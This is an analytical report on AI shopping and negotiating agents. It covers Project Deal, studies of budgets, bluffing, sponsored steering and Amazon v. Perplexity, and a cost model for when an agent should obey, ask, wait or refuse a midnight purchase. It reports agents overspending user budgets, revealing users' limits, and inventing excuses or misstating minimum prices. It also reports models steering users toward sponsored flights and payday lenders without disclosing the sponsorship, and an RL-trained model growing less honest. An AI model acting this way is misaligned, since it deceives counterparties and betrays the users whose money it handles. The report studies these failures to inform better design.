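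The user's urgency may affect how the agent bargains even if the agent never mentions the deadline. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) compared agents that saw a numerical countdown with agents that were reminded every turn to act with urgency. The reminders led to more deals, although they contained no information about how much time was left. If the user's "hurry" stays in the agent's instructions, it could have the same effect. That could help the user get the jacket, but the agent may also concede too much to close the deal.

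### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents on real people's belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to bargain. Each person received a $100 budget, and their Claude agents then advertised and haggled on Slack without consulting anyone. In the run whose results were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

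Anthropic also ran three copies of the market for comparison. In two of the four runs, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which are substantial differences given the median price of $12. One employee's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

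The employees didn't notice the difference, rating Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. With so few people, the survey could have missed a moderate difference in satisfaction. But a user probably couldn't detect a loss of $2.45 without seeing what another agent would have paid. Anthropic has since released newer versions of both models, but people could still have unequal agents without knowing it.

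Telling an agent to be aggressive had no clear benefit. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had asked for higher prices to begin with. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid no less. A better price is also not always a better result for the user. One employee told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", but another wanted colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler", and an agent that pushed a colleague for an extra $3 would have served him badly.

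Another man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had an accurate profile of his taste but no information about his belongings. He probably didn't want the purchase at the time and wouldn't have wanted it on reflection, but because the agents never checked back with their users, he had no chance to say so.

Anthropic found a similar problem in *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which employees at six offices sent agents to trade books. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their users, not because they traded badly. When Anthropic reran the trading with other models and instructions, the choice of model again affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did.

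Instructions can still matter. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a competition organised at MIT. According to Liang and Xu, 286 people wrote instructions for agents that held 182,812 negotiations, and warm language strongly affected the outcomes. Contestants refining a strategy can probably get more out of instructions than office workers in a ten-minute interview, and most shoppers will be more like the office workers.

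Even a company's best model may bargain poorly for its user. In Liang and Xu's matches between different companies' models, Google's best model, Gemini 3 Pro, took 67% of the gain as a buyer, while Alibaba's best, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% as a seller. When a model bargained against a copy of itself, buyers averaged 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. A user comparing agents would need to know how each one bargains as a buyer, which general measures of ability do not show.

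### Broken budgets and bad deals

The employees in Project Deal at least received goods at prices both sides thought fair. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for deals that the user should never have made. They had nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and property. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and a budget, while the seller's agent also knew an estimated wholesale cost. Budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below wholesale, and at that lowest budget the agents should usually have walked away.

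Some agents exceeded the budget instead. Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B did so in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%. The more capable models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did so in about 0.5% to 3%. The violations happened when the budget was below the retail price, so they most affected the users who could least afford them. An agent whose $100 limit is written only in its instructions could make the same mistake.

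Generous budgets caused a different problem. Zhu and colleagues told buyers not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but many did when the seller asked. Some sellers then based their offers on the budget, and some buyers paid more than the listed retail price. The average discount was also almost nine percentage points smaller with the most generous budget than with the tightest. Part of that gap may exist because an agent that respects a low budget can only complete deals with large discounts. But the transcripts suggest that agents with generous budgets often accepted the first price within the budget, despite instructions to get the lowest one.

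A spending limit is a poor substitute for a target price. If a user raises their clothing limit to $200 after a pay rise, an agent that stops bargaining once the price is within the limit will accept higher prices for the same clothes. The provider could reduce this risk by having the agent bargain from the market price and use the limit only to decide when to end the negotiation.

The models in this study are now old, and newer models break limits less often. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6% and the best models in none. But keeping a limit secret is harder than obeying it. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, in negotiations over refunds, bills, sales and similar matters for a simulated user.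 Depending on the model, they revealed the user's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. Sixteen of the 17 revealed it more often than they broke it.

When an agent revealed its limit, Liu's opponent program offered exactly that limit. A simple rule-based agent captured 70% of the available gain by bargaining carefully, but none once Liu added a sentence revealing its limit. Liu notes that AI opponents often fail to exploit what they learn, so this is a worst case. The program also became less generous if the agent admitted to a deadline, a lack of alternatives or eagerness. Models revealed such facts in up to 13% of negotiations.

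In 30% of the situations, Liu also had the user tighten the limit partway through. Of the deals that agents made after the change, 13% met the old limit but not the new one. Unlike in the jacket example, the later instruction here is the stricter one, and it is clear which one the user wants followed. An agent that can't reliably apply a clear update is not ready to weigh a rule set in January against an order given at midnight.

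### What a description gives away

A buyer's agent can reveal roughly what its user would pay without stating a number. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had agents shop for wireless headphones by talking with a sales agent. Some received no budget but were given a description of the customer, such as a graduate student for whom "every dollar matters" or an audiophile with an expensive home system. Others received a budget between $50 and $500 and were told to keep it confidential. Another model then read each conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay.

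When the agent had a budget to keep secret, the estimate rose by only 21 cents for every extra dollar in it, compared with a dollar for every extra dollar Alavi and Nozari had in mind when the agent had a description they had written. On average, the estimating model put the student at $88, when the intended figure was $50, and the audiophile at $510, when it was $500.

Alavi and Nozari call the cause "role coherence". An agent representing a student shops like a student, questioning whether a $40 upgrade is worth it, while an agent representing an audiophile asks about technical details and doesn't object to a $400 price. They removed every reference to the customer's job, possessions and way of life from the conversations, and the estimates still rose by 93 cents per dollar. They also rewrote the original descriptions without financial words. The figure then fell to 85 cents, so explicit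 talk of money explained only part of the effect.

Alavi and Nozari assigned a price to each invented customer description, and the estimating model largely recovered it, so the experiment doesn't measure what any real customer would pay. Estimates averaged $290 for one alternative description of a $300 customer and $480 for another. Every agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, and models from two different companies might interpret each other's messages less accurately. The seller also didn't use the estimates to charge more. The experiment is good evidence that the conversation contains information about what a customer would pay, but not that shops are already using it.

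A user who wants a good price therefore has a reason to give the agent a confidential figure and keep personal details out of the bargaining. But a budget alone doesn't help an agent choose between a warm jacket and a light one. Alavi and Nozari suggest putting an intermediary between the user and the agent that talks to the seller, so that the shop receives only a generic request. For example, one agent could use everything it knows to choose the jacket, and another could bargain knowing only the model, the size and a maximum price. The bargaining agent would then not see the midnight message either.

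### What the agent owes the other side

So far this report has considered only the user's interests, but what the agent says also affects the other party. People disagree least about whether an agent may misstate facts. If the user is selling a bike with bad brakes, the agent shouldn't say that the brakes work. A buyer who relies on such a false statement can often cancel the contract or claim damages. A human agent who knowingly makes one can be personally liable, even if the client ordered it.

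Whether an agent should volunteer facts that nobody asks for is more debatable. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), a New Orleans merchant who had learned that the War of 1812 was over bought tobacco before the news raised its price. The US Supreme Court said that he had no general duty to share the news, though neither side could mislead the other. Courts and legislatures have since added many exceptions, especially for hidden defects that a seller knows about. But an agent that notices a stranger's jacket is underpriced can usually buy it without comment, though a user buying from a colleague might prefer the agent to mention the low price.

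Agents also say false things that benefit nobody. In Project Deal, one agent explained a slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects the model was imitating a person chatting online. The remark did no harm, but the same habit could lead an agent to invent a service history for a used car.

The usual view is that the agent owes its user confidentiality about the reservation price and has no duty to disclose it to the other side. Liu counts revealing the limit as a breach of duty, just like accepting a deal beyond it. The strongest reason to be more open is that secrecy can prevent good trades. If the owner would take $90 and the user would pay $100, both gain from a sale, but they may lose it if each holds out for a better price. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, cite a theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite that, in general,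 no voluntary bargaining system can guarantee every worthwhile trade when both sides have private limits and an incentive to misstate them. That is a reason to design better marketplaces, perhaps with a neutral program that collects both limits, but not a good reason for one agent to reveal its user's limit to an opponent that keeps its own secret.

Bluffing is more contested, as when a user who would pay $143 tells the agent to say, "I can't go above $100." In a 1968 essay, *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?*, Albert Carr compared business to poker, where players expect bluffs and don't think worse of each other for them. American lawyers' ethics rules are partly consistent with this. They forbid false statements of material fact, but an official comment says that negotiators ordinarily don't treat claims about an acceptable settlement as such statements. Inventing a rival offer is riskier.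 In 1952 the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had obtained a higher rent by making up another offer. By these standards, an agent could lie about its user's limit but not about a cheaper jacket elsewhere.

Anthropic sets a stricter standard in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which rules out even white lies. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side of a negotiation without representing that side's interests. Under this standard, Claude could refuse to reveal the user's limit but could not lie about it.

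Its models don't always behave this way. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, haggle over groceries. Another model, GPT-5.2, rated how honest the agents were about their own negotiating limits, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness at their own expense. Agents that knew both sides' limits averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, roughly "misleading but technically true". In one conversation, an Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one. The instructions cast the models as shoppers and market vendors, so they may have been playing a part. A second judge gave somewhat different scores, but both judges rated Opus 4.7 the least honest of the five overall.

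The misleading talk didn't seem to help. Agents that knew the other side's limit got less than half of the gain, while opponents who had to guess opened with more ambitious offers and did better. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this to Thomas Schelling's observation that weakness can be a strength in bargaining, because a negotiator who is unable to concede can't be pressured into it.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own gain without rewarding deception. It got better prices and became less honest. The trained buyer's advantage almost disappeared when the researchers removed its messages and left only its offers. One version of the trained seller charged more, on average, than the most the buyer should have paid. A provider that rewards its agent for saving money could therefore end up with one that bluffs without any user telling it to.

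A provider seems justified in refusing to let its agents bluff, provided it tells users beforehand. Its policy applies to millions of negotiations, and if sellers learn that its agents lie about their limits, they will stop believing the truthful ones. An agent known never to lie can say "this is my final offer" and be believed. The case for letting users order a bluff is that human hagglers do it, sellers expect it, and a loyal agent shouldn't bargain at a disadvantage, but an agent that doesn't bluff can still open low, decline to name a limit and walk away.

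Under the January rule, the agent can use a truthful version of the line. If the user has capped its spending at $100, it can say that it has no authority to go higher. But if it expects the user to approve $130 when asked, the statement is a bluff, even though it is technically true.

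## Can an agent be loyal if its provider earns money from sellers?

A shopping or negotiating agent costs money to run, and the user may not pay for it. If sellers pay, the provider may earn more when the user buys a jacket than when the user stops shopping and goes to bed. How much more depends on what the sellers pay for.

### What the provider earns from the midnight order

With a subscription of $20 a month, the provider earns the same amount whatever the user does about the jacket. It has no reason to encourage an impulse purchase and some reason to prevent one, since a user who regrets a purchase may cancel. But subscriptions create another conflict, because the provider profits from people who pay and don't use the service, as did the gyms that DellaVigna and Malmendier studied. The Competition and Markets Authority hopes that agents will flag subscriptions their users have stopped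 using, which could include the subscription to the agent itself.

Suppose instead that shops pay the provider a 5% commission. The provider then earns $6.50 if the user buys the $130 jacket and nothing if the user keeps to the January limit. It also earns a dollar less if the agent haggles the price down by $20. If shops take back the commission on returned goods, the provider has a reason to avoid purchases that users regret, but only those they return.

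An agent can end up encouraging users to overspend even if nobody at the company wants that. Suppose the company tests a reminder about spending limits, and the reminder stops 300,000 of a million orders like this one. The company would see revenue fall by $1.95 million, but it would not learn how the users felt in April unless someone asked them.

A marketplace selling its own stock has more at stake. With a 30% margin, it makes $39 on the jacket, but only if the user buys it there. It therefore has a reason to steer the user away from other shops as well as to encourage the purchase.

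Advertisers often pay for views or clicks, so the provider keeps that money even if the user buys nothing. But advertisers base their bids on how much the ads sell. If a shop makes $40 on each jacket and one click in 50 leads to a sale, a click is worth at most 80 cents to the shop. An agent whose reminders halved the rate of sales would cut that to 40 cents. Advertising income therefore depends indirectly on purchases, and more so as advertisers get better at tracing sales to ads.

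Even if the user cancels the order a minute later, the provider has also learned that this user gives in to countdowns. The data's value depends on how the provider uses it, for example to target ads.

### How the main providers earn their money

Amazon has most of these sources of income. It sells its own goods, charges other merchants to sell on its site, and sells advertising in its search results. When its Buy for Me feature orders from another company's website, Amazon can see what the shopper buys there even if it earns no margin on the goods. Amazon has reported larger orders among its assistant's users, and it benefits from those orders whether or not the assistant caused them.

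When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in 2025, it charged merchants a small fee on each completed purchase and said the fee did not influence which products ChatGPT showed. But it also said that when ranking shops that sold the same product, ChatGPT considered whether they had enabled Instant Checkout. OpenAI later let merchants use their own checkouts, explaining in a blog post quoted by MediaPost that the first version had not been flexible enough. ChatGPT Wallet gives OpenAI another opportunity to charge for purchases.

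Advertising has grown much faster. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced the first tests in January. By the end of August, ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In early December, OpenAI's chief financial officer put the rate at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The latest rate follows a spike on Cyber Monday, so it may not last.

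In January OpenAI also published principles for this business. It promised to label ads and keep them separate from answers, to keep conversations private from advertisers, and to always offer a way to avoid ads. The most important promise is that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." OpenAI also promised not to optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT, but made no similar promise about how much they buy.

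Even an ad that influences no answer can reach the user at a vulnerable moment. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that OpenAI chooses ads partly by using a custom language model to interpret what the user wants over several turns of conversation. Someone who has spent ten minutes asking about jackets is an obvious target. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced more tools for measuring what ads achieve, which should tie advertising income more closely to sales.

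For now, OpenAI mostly keeps advertising and buying apart. Only users on the Free and cheap Go plans see ads, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场 覆盖国家总数增至89个* (2026). ChatGPT Wallet opened on the Pro plan, which has none, so an OpenAI agent that can pay for the jacket works for someone who doesn't see OpenAI's ads. This will change if OpenAI brings the wallet to the plans with ads.

Google has long earned most of its revenue from advertising. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google extended ads to AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, on desktop in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December 2025. In January 2026 it began testing Direct Offers, which let an advertiser show a special discount to someone in Google's conversational search who seems ready to buy. The discount may be genuine, but the user sees it when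 they are least likely to think about a monthly spending limit.

Anthropic, by contrast, has said publicly that Claude will remain ad-free because conversations with it should be a "place to think", AiNews reported in February 2026. The company earns money mainly from subscriptions and from businesses that use its models. Its pledge against advertising doesn't by itself rule out commissions on purchases, so Anthropic would have to clarify its position on them if Claude became a regular shopping agent.

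Providers can also have financial ties to a marketplace even if they earn nothing on a particular sale. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* reports that Amazon's partnership with OpenAI, announced in February 2026, included a $50 billion investment. Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic.

### Telling a model to favour a sponsor

A provider's income from sellers harms users only if it affects what the agent does. The provider could write a preference for sponsors into the agent's instructions, or train the model on sales figures. Researchers have mostly tested written instructions, which are easier to imitate from outside the company.

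*Ads in AI Chatbots* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The instructions encouraged the models to favour airlines that paid the site a commission, but did not require it. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at little more than half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%.

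Wu and colleagues then varied the commission and the user's wealth to find out what the models were responding to. They assumed that the log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight were

α + β × (c_n − c_s)/w + γ × r × c_s

where c_s and c_n are the prices of the sponsored and ordinary flights, w is the user's wealth and r is the commission rate. A high α means that the model favours sponsors whatever the figures. A high β means that it cares about the extra cost to the user, and a high γ means that it cares about the company's commission. Most models started out favouring sponsors and recommended them less when the extra cost mattered more to the user, but they responded less consistently to the size of the commission. They seem to have been following a hint in their instructions more than working out how to make the company money.

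Models gave wealthier users worse advice, recommending the sponsored flight to them 64% of the time on average, compared with 49% for poorer users. An agent that remembers what its user can afford could therefore become less careful with that user's money.

When the researchers told the models to serve only the customer, most recommended the sponsored flight less often. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more often, in some settings more than 90% of the time. A provider therefore can't assume that an instruction to be loyal will work, and would have to test it on each model.

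Another test was closer to the jacket order: the user asked to book a flight with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 still brought up the more expensive sponsored flight in 81% to 94% of cases, depending on the setting. On average, in 65% of the cases where models mentioned such a flight, they did not make clear that it was sponsored. They made no false claims about either flight, so a rule against lying would not have ruled out either behavior.

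### Did people notice?

Wu's experiments used simulated users. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, expecting to receive it. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, and others talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

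| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any steering and picked out the right books* |
|---|---|---|
| At the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

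*Average share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were, counting people who noticed nothing as zero.

Talking to a chatbot had little effect on people's choices until the researchers told it to sell. Position alone, which strongly affected the buying agents in ACES, barely affected these people. The persuasion worked partly by making the alternatives sound worse. Models rarely made things up, but they added caveats to books that were not sponsored or described them in a flat sentence or two. Conversations with more of these caveats and flat descriptions were more likely to end in a sponsored choice.

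The labels and warning reduced sponsored choices by less than six percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Without them, only 22% of people reported any bias.

The results do not show that the steering left people worse off. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the others. About a third of participants kept their book when offered $1 instead, and persuasion made no reliable difference to that share. After the researchers revealed the steering, most of those who had wanted their book still did, but the share who kept it fell by about five percentage points in the groups the chatbot had persuaded, compared with about one point in the search group.

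Choosing a book worth a few dollars is a matter of taste, and nobody in the experiment was exceeding a budget, so any loss is less clear than when a user pays $20 more for an identical jacket. But the experiment does suggest that asking users whether they are satisfied would not reveal much steering.

Salvi's experiment also provides some support for OpenAI's separation of ads from answers. Sponsored books the chatbot described neutrally did little better than chance, so an ad beneath an honest answer is probably much less persuasive than an answer written to sell. OpenAI's newer format may be closer to the persuasive chatbot. *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents in September, in which a user who clicks an ad can talk to an agent sponsored by the advertiser. The user knows that a business is behind the agent, but knowing about the sponsorship gave little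 protection in the experiment.

Users can sometimes avoid sponsored recommendations by first asking for a neutral comparison table. Maier and colleagues repeated Wu's flight test with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. When the user asked for a table, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 1% of the time, down from 46.9%, and the OpenAI models never recommended it. The table put both prices side by side, which made a large difference hard to ignore. A table would help less with two jackets that differ in warmth and style, and a user rushing to beat a countdown is unlikely to ask for one.

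Maier and colleagues also had the models act as assistants sponsored by payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest. When a user described being in financial distress, the two OpenAI models promoted such a lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 96%. The researchers did not test a defence against this. A comparison of lenders would not help someone who should not take out the loan.

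The Competition and Markets Authority published its "faithful servant" warning on March 9, a month before Wu's and Salvi's papers. It was concerned that agents might steer people towards products that were more profitable for a business but suited them less. It thought an agent that steers or pressures people in ways that harm their economic interests is probably breaking British consumer law. But it also expected personalisation to make steering harder to detect, because each user gets different suggestions and has nothing to compare them with.

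### Amazon v. Perplexity

Users could avoid a marketplace's own agent by using one from another company. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 to stop this, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

On the same day as the British warning, a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off Amazon while the case continued. The judge thought the customers' permission was probably not enough without Amazon's, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

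The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, overturned that order on August 4. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), no federal appeals court had previously considered how the act applies to AI agents. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that Perplexity probably does not "access" Amazon's computers, because the user does so with the help of Perplexity's tool. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless". On September 10 the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

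Amazon has a reasonable case for some control. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store, and Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. A shop has good reasons to know when software is using a customer's account, because it has to tell legitimate agents from thieves and it gets the complaint when an agent orders the wrong size. Amazon has pointed out that food delivery apps and travel agencies identify themselves to the businesses they deal with.

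The case against excluding outside agents is that customers may choose their own tools. Judge Milan Smith wrote for the appeals court that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". The ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law. Amazon also has a commercial interest in keeping other agents out, as Perplexity has argued. An outside agent that ignores ads and leaves when it finds a better price threatens several of Amazon's sources of income, and Amazon offers its own agent.

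Amazon's arguments provide stronger support for requiring agents to identify themselves than for blocking every agent that does. But a shop that can identify agents can also block them, which gives their makers a reason to hide them. An identification requirement would work better alongside a requirement that shops admit agents, as in Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act.

The August ruling does not require shops to admit agents. The judges found that Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking laws and that the other conditions for an injunction, including the public interest, also favoured Perplexity. But they limited the ruling to the facts before them and left open other kinds of liability, as Retail Insight Network reported. Amazon has since blocked Meta's Muse. An agent that gets into Amazon may still be disloyal, because its provider may take money from other shops.

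### Keeping sellers' money from shaping the agent's choices

Disclosure is the simplest remedy, but the main objection to it is Salvi's experiment, in which more than half of the people who saw the labels still chose sponsored books. A label that states what the sponsorship costs the user might do better. "We earn $6.50 on this jacket, and another shop sells it for $110" gives the user something to act on, as a clear statement of the cost of cash would have done for Schwab's clients. The interface, rather than the model, should display this, because Wu's models often left the sponsorship out. Product labels would still not reveal steering through the agent's questions, which *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines. For example, an agent that asks "How soon do you need it?" but never "What have you already spent this month?" has influenced the purchase before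 it shows any jackets.

Lawmakers could forbid providers from favouring their own products. The EU's Digital Markets Act already restricts this practice on the largest platforms, and *Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2021 study that found Amazon's recommendations favoured its own brands over comparable products. Providers can have a strong incentive to do this. *Welfare Effects of Self-Preferencing by a Platform* (2025) estimated that a pricing tool designed to maximise Airbnb's commissions would raise them by 38% on average, while reducing the total benefit to society by 5%. In the jacket example, the main objection to a ban is that it protects competing sellers more than it protects the buyer from an impulse. A provider that takes the same commission from every shop has no reason to prefer one jacket to another, but it still earns more if the user buys one.

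Only a provider paid by the user, in a way that does not depend on purchases, avoids both problems. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) argues more broadly that users, rather than platforms, should control agents. The form of payment matters because an agent that kept a share of the "savings" would profit when the user bought a $130 jacket marked down from $260. A flat fee is better, but many people will not pay it. A $20 monthly fee comes to $240 a year, a fifth of what the user with the $100 limit plans to spend on clothes. The people trying hardest to spend less are therefore likely to use agents that sellers pay for. Public funding might help, as might including an agent with a bank account, though banks earn money from card payments and credit.

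Salvi and colleagues recommend independent audits of both the agents' instructions and their behaviour. But a company can dispute almost anything an outsider finds. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) repeated an audit of Amazon's product rankings by the news organisation The Markup, which had trained a model to imitate the rankings and then examined that model. The most important factor again appeared to be whether a product was an Amazon brand. But Amazon could reply that this result described the model rather than its actual rankings, and an auditor who chose a different model could get a different result.

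Small errors in an audit can also hide an agent's bias toward sponsored products. In Maier's first attempt to repeat Wu's test, the model that classified the answers ran out of space before giving its classification, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, compared with about 65% implied by the original results. Auditors therefore need access to the agent's instructions and records, but a provider may resist for fear of exposing trade secrets or its users' data.

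With that access, an auditor could test how the agent handles the conflict between the January limit and the midnight order. The auditor would give the agent the same limit and order many times, changing only whether the provider earns a commission on the jacket. If the agent mentions the limit less often when there is a commission, the provider is using the user's conflicting wants to its own advantage, even if each answer looks reasonable by itself.

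## When should an agent obey, ask, wait or refuse?

Even if its provider earns nothing from the jacket, an agent has to decide whether to place the midnight order, ask the user a question first, wait until morning, or refuse. The best choice depends on how likely the user is to regret the purchase and how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

### What each mistake costs

Let p be the chance that the order is an impulse the user would regret. In the earlier example of present bias, two users typed the same order for a $130 jacket. One got $100 worth of enjoyment from it and so lost $30, while the other valued it at $139 and gained $9.

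| | The user would regret it | The user really wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | −$30 | +$9 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Ask, and get a reliable answer | −$2 | +$7 |

On average, obeying is worth 9(1 − p) − 30p, or 9 − 39p. Refusing is worth nothing in either case, so it beats obeying only when p exceeds 9/39, about 0.23. If answering a question costs the user $2 in time and annoyance and always reveals which kind of user the agent has, as the last row assumes, asking is worth 7 − 9p. It beats obeying when p is above 2/30, about 0.07, and beats refusing when p is below 7/9, about 0.78.

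The figures in the table are based on the calm user's standards. At midnight the first user also expects to come out $9 ahead, and by the midnight standard the agent should always obey. The calculation is therefore useful only to a provider that has decided to give the calmer judgment some weight.

Whether to ask also depends on the price. If the costs of mistakes scale with the price, the two possible mistakes on a $13 pair of socks cost $3 and $0.90, so a $2 question costs more than its answer could be worth. For a $1,300 sofa, asking is better than obeying once p exceeds 0.7%.

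The table makes refusal look better than it is because it includes only the loss of the jacket. A refused user also has to argue with the agent or open a browser, and may trust the agent less afterwards. If the user would pay more than $2 to avoid this, asking is better than refusing at every value of p, provided the answer is reliable.

### What the January rule adds

The clothing limit raises p but doesn't settle whether the user would regret the order. Suppose 1 in 20 orders like this one is an impulse the user would regret. Before the limit is considered, p is 0.05, and the agent should buy the jacket. Now suppose people who would regret such an order are three times as likely as others to have set a clothing limit. The odds of regret rise from 1:19 to 3:19, so p is about 0.14, and the agent should ask.

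If the user has also returned everything they bought after midnight this year, and that record is four times as common among people who would regret the order as among those who wouldn't, p rises to about 0.39, assuming the two facts are independent. That is still well below the 0.78 needed for refusing to be better than asking a reliable question. If p starts at one in 20, the evidence would have to multiply the odds by more than 66 to reach that threshold.

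These ratios are invented, and a provider would have to estimate real ones from returns and from what users report a month later. Other evidence would lower p, such as a pay rise or an earlier breach the user was glad of. An agent that counts only evidence of regret will mistake many changes of mind for lapses.

### Asking at midnight or in the morning

Asking the user helps only if the answer differs from the original order. A user who still feels the impulse will say yes, and the agent will then carry out the same order at an extra cost of $2.

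Let q be the share of impulsive buyers who change their minds when the agent asks. Asking is then worth 9(1 − p) − 30p(1 − q) − 2. If q is one half, asking is the best choice only when p is between about 0.13 and 0.29. If q is below about 0.29, asking is never best. In Yan's experiment, people who had written their own rules turned down only 39% of the purchases their assistant proposed. A user who has just typed an order is probably harder to dissuade, because the purchase was their own idea.

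The agent can raise q by telling the user something new. "You have $20 left in your March limit, and this timer restarted yesterday" gives the user a reason to reconsider, while "Are you sure?" gives none.

The agent can also wait and ask in the morning. If the timer is fake, the user loses little by waiting. If the timer is genuine and the offer has an even chance of disappearing overnight, waiting is best when p is between about 0.19 and 0.56. This assumes that the user's morning answer is reliable and that the delay itself costs $2. If the offer is certain to expire overnight, waiting amounts to refusing without telling the user.

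With a real deadline, the agent could instead buy the jacket now and ask in the morning whether to keep it. If a return costs $5 and the user always returns a jacket they regret buying, this is better than both obeying and refusing when p is between 0.08 and 0.5. EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases for any reason, while American shops mostly set their own terms. However, the gym members who took more than two months to cancel suggest that many people would not make the return, so the agent should prepare it for them. It should also ask before the jacket arrives, since people tend to value things more once they own them, as they did with the coffee mugs.

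### Do delays and prompts work?

The best evidence for waiting comes from *Waiting to Choose* (Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, 2022), which separated when people learned about their options from when they chose. In several experiments, including one in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, people who had to wait before choosing were considerably more willing to choose a larger, later reward. Present bias alone doesn't predict this, because the smaller reward was still available immediately when they chose, so time to think seems to help by itself.

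A delay can also matter for purchases made in anger or despair. *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) compared American states before and after they changed their waiting-period laws, and estimated that making buyers wait a few days cut gun homicides by about 17%. This is evidence that some strong impulses pass within days, but we can learn little from it about how many people would decide against buying a jacket if they waited overnight.

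Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) studied a situation closer to a shopping agent's in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*. When people try to open social media, the app makes them pause and then asks whether they still want to. Over six weeks, 280 users decided not to open it 36% of the time. They had chosen to install the app, so other people might be less responsive. In a second experiment, offering people an easy way to back out had the largest effect, while a message encouraging them to deliberate did little. An agent may therefore do better to put a clear "Leave it" button beside "Buy" than to write a message about budgeting.

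Some shoppers want this kind of help. Moser, Schoenebeck and Resnick (2019) surveyed 151 online impulse buyers for *Impulse Buying*, and respondents asked for tools including spending limits, forced delays and a checkout that takes more effort.

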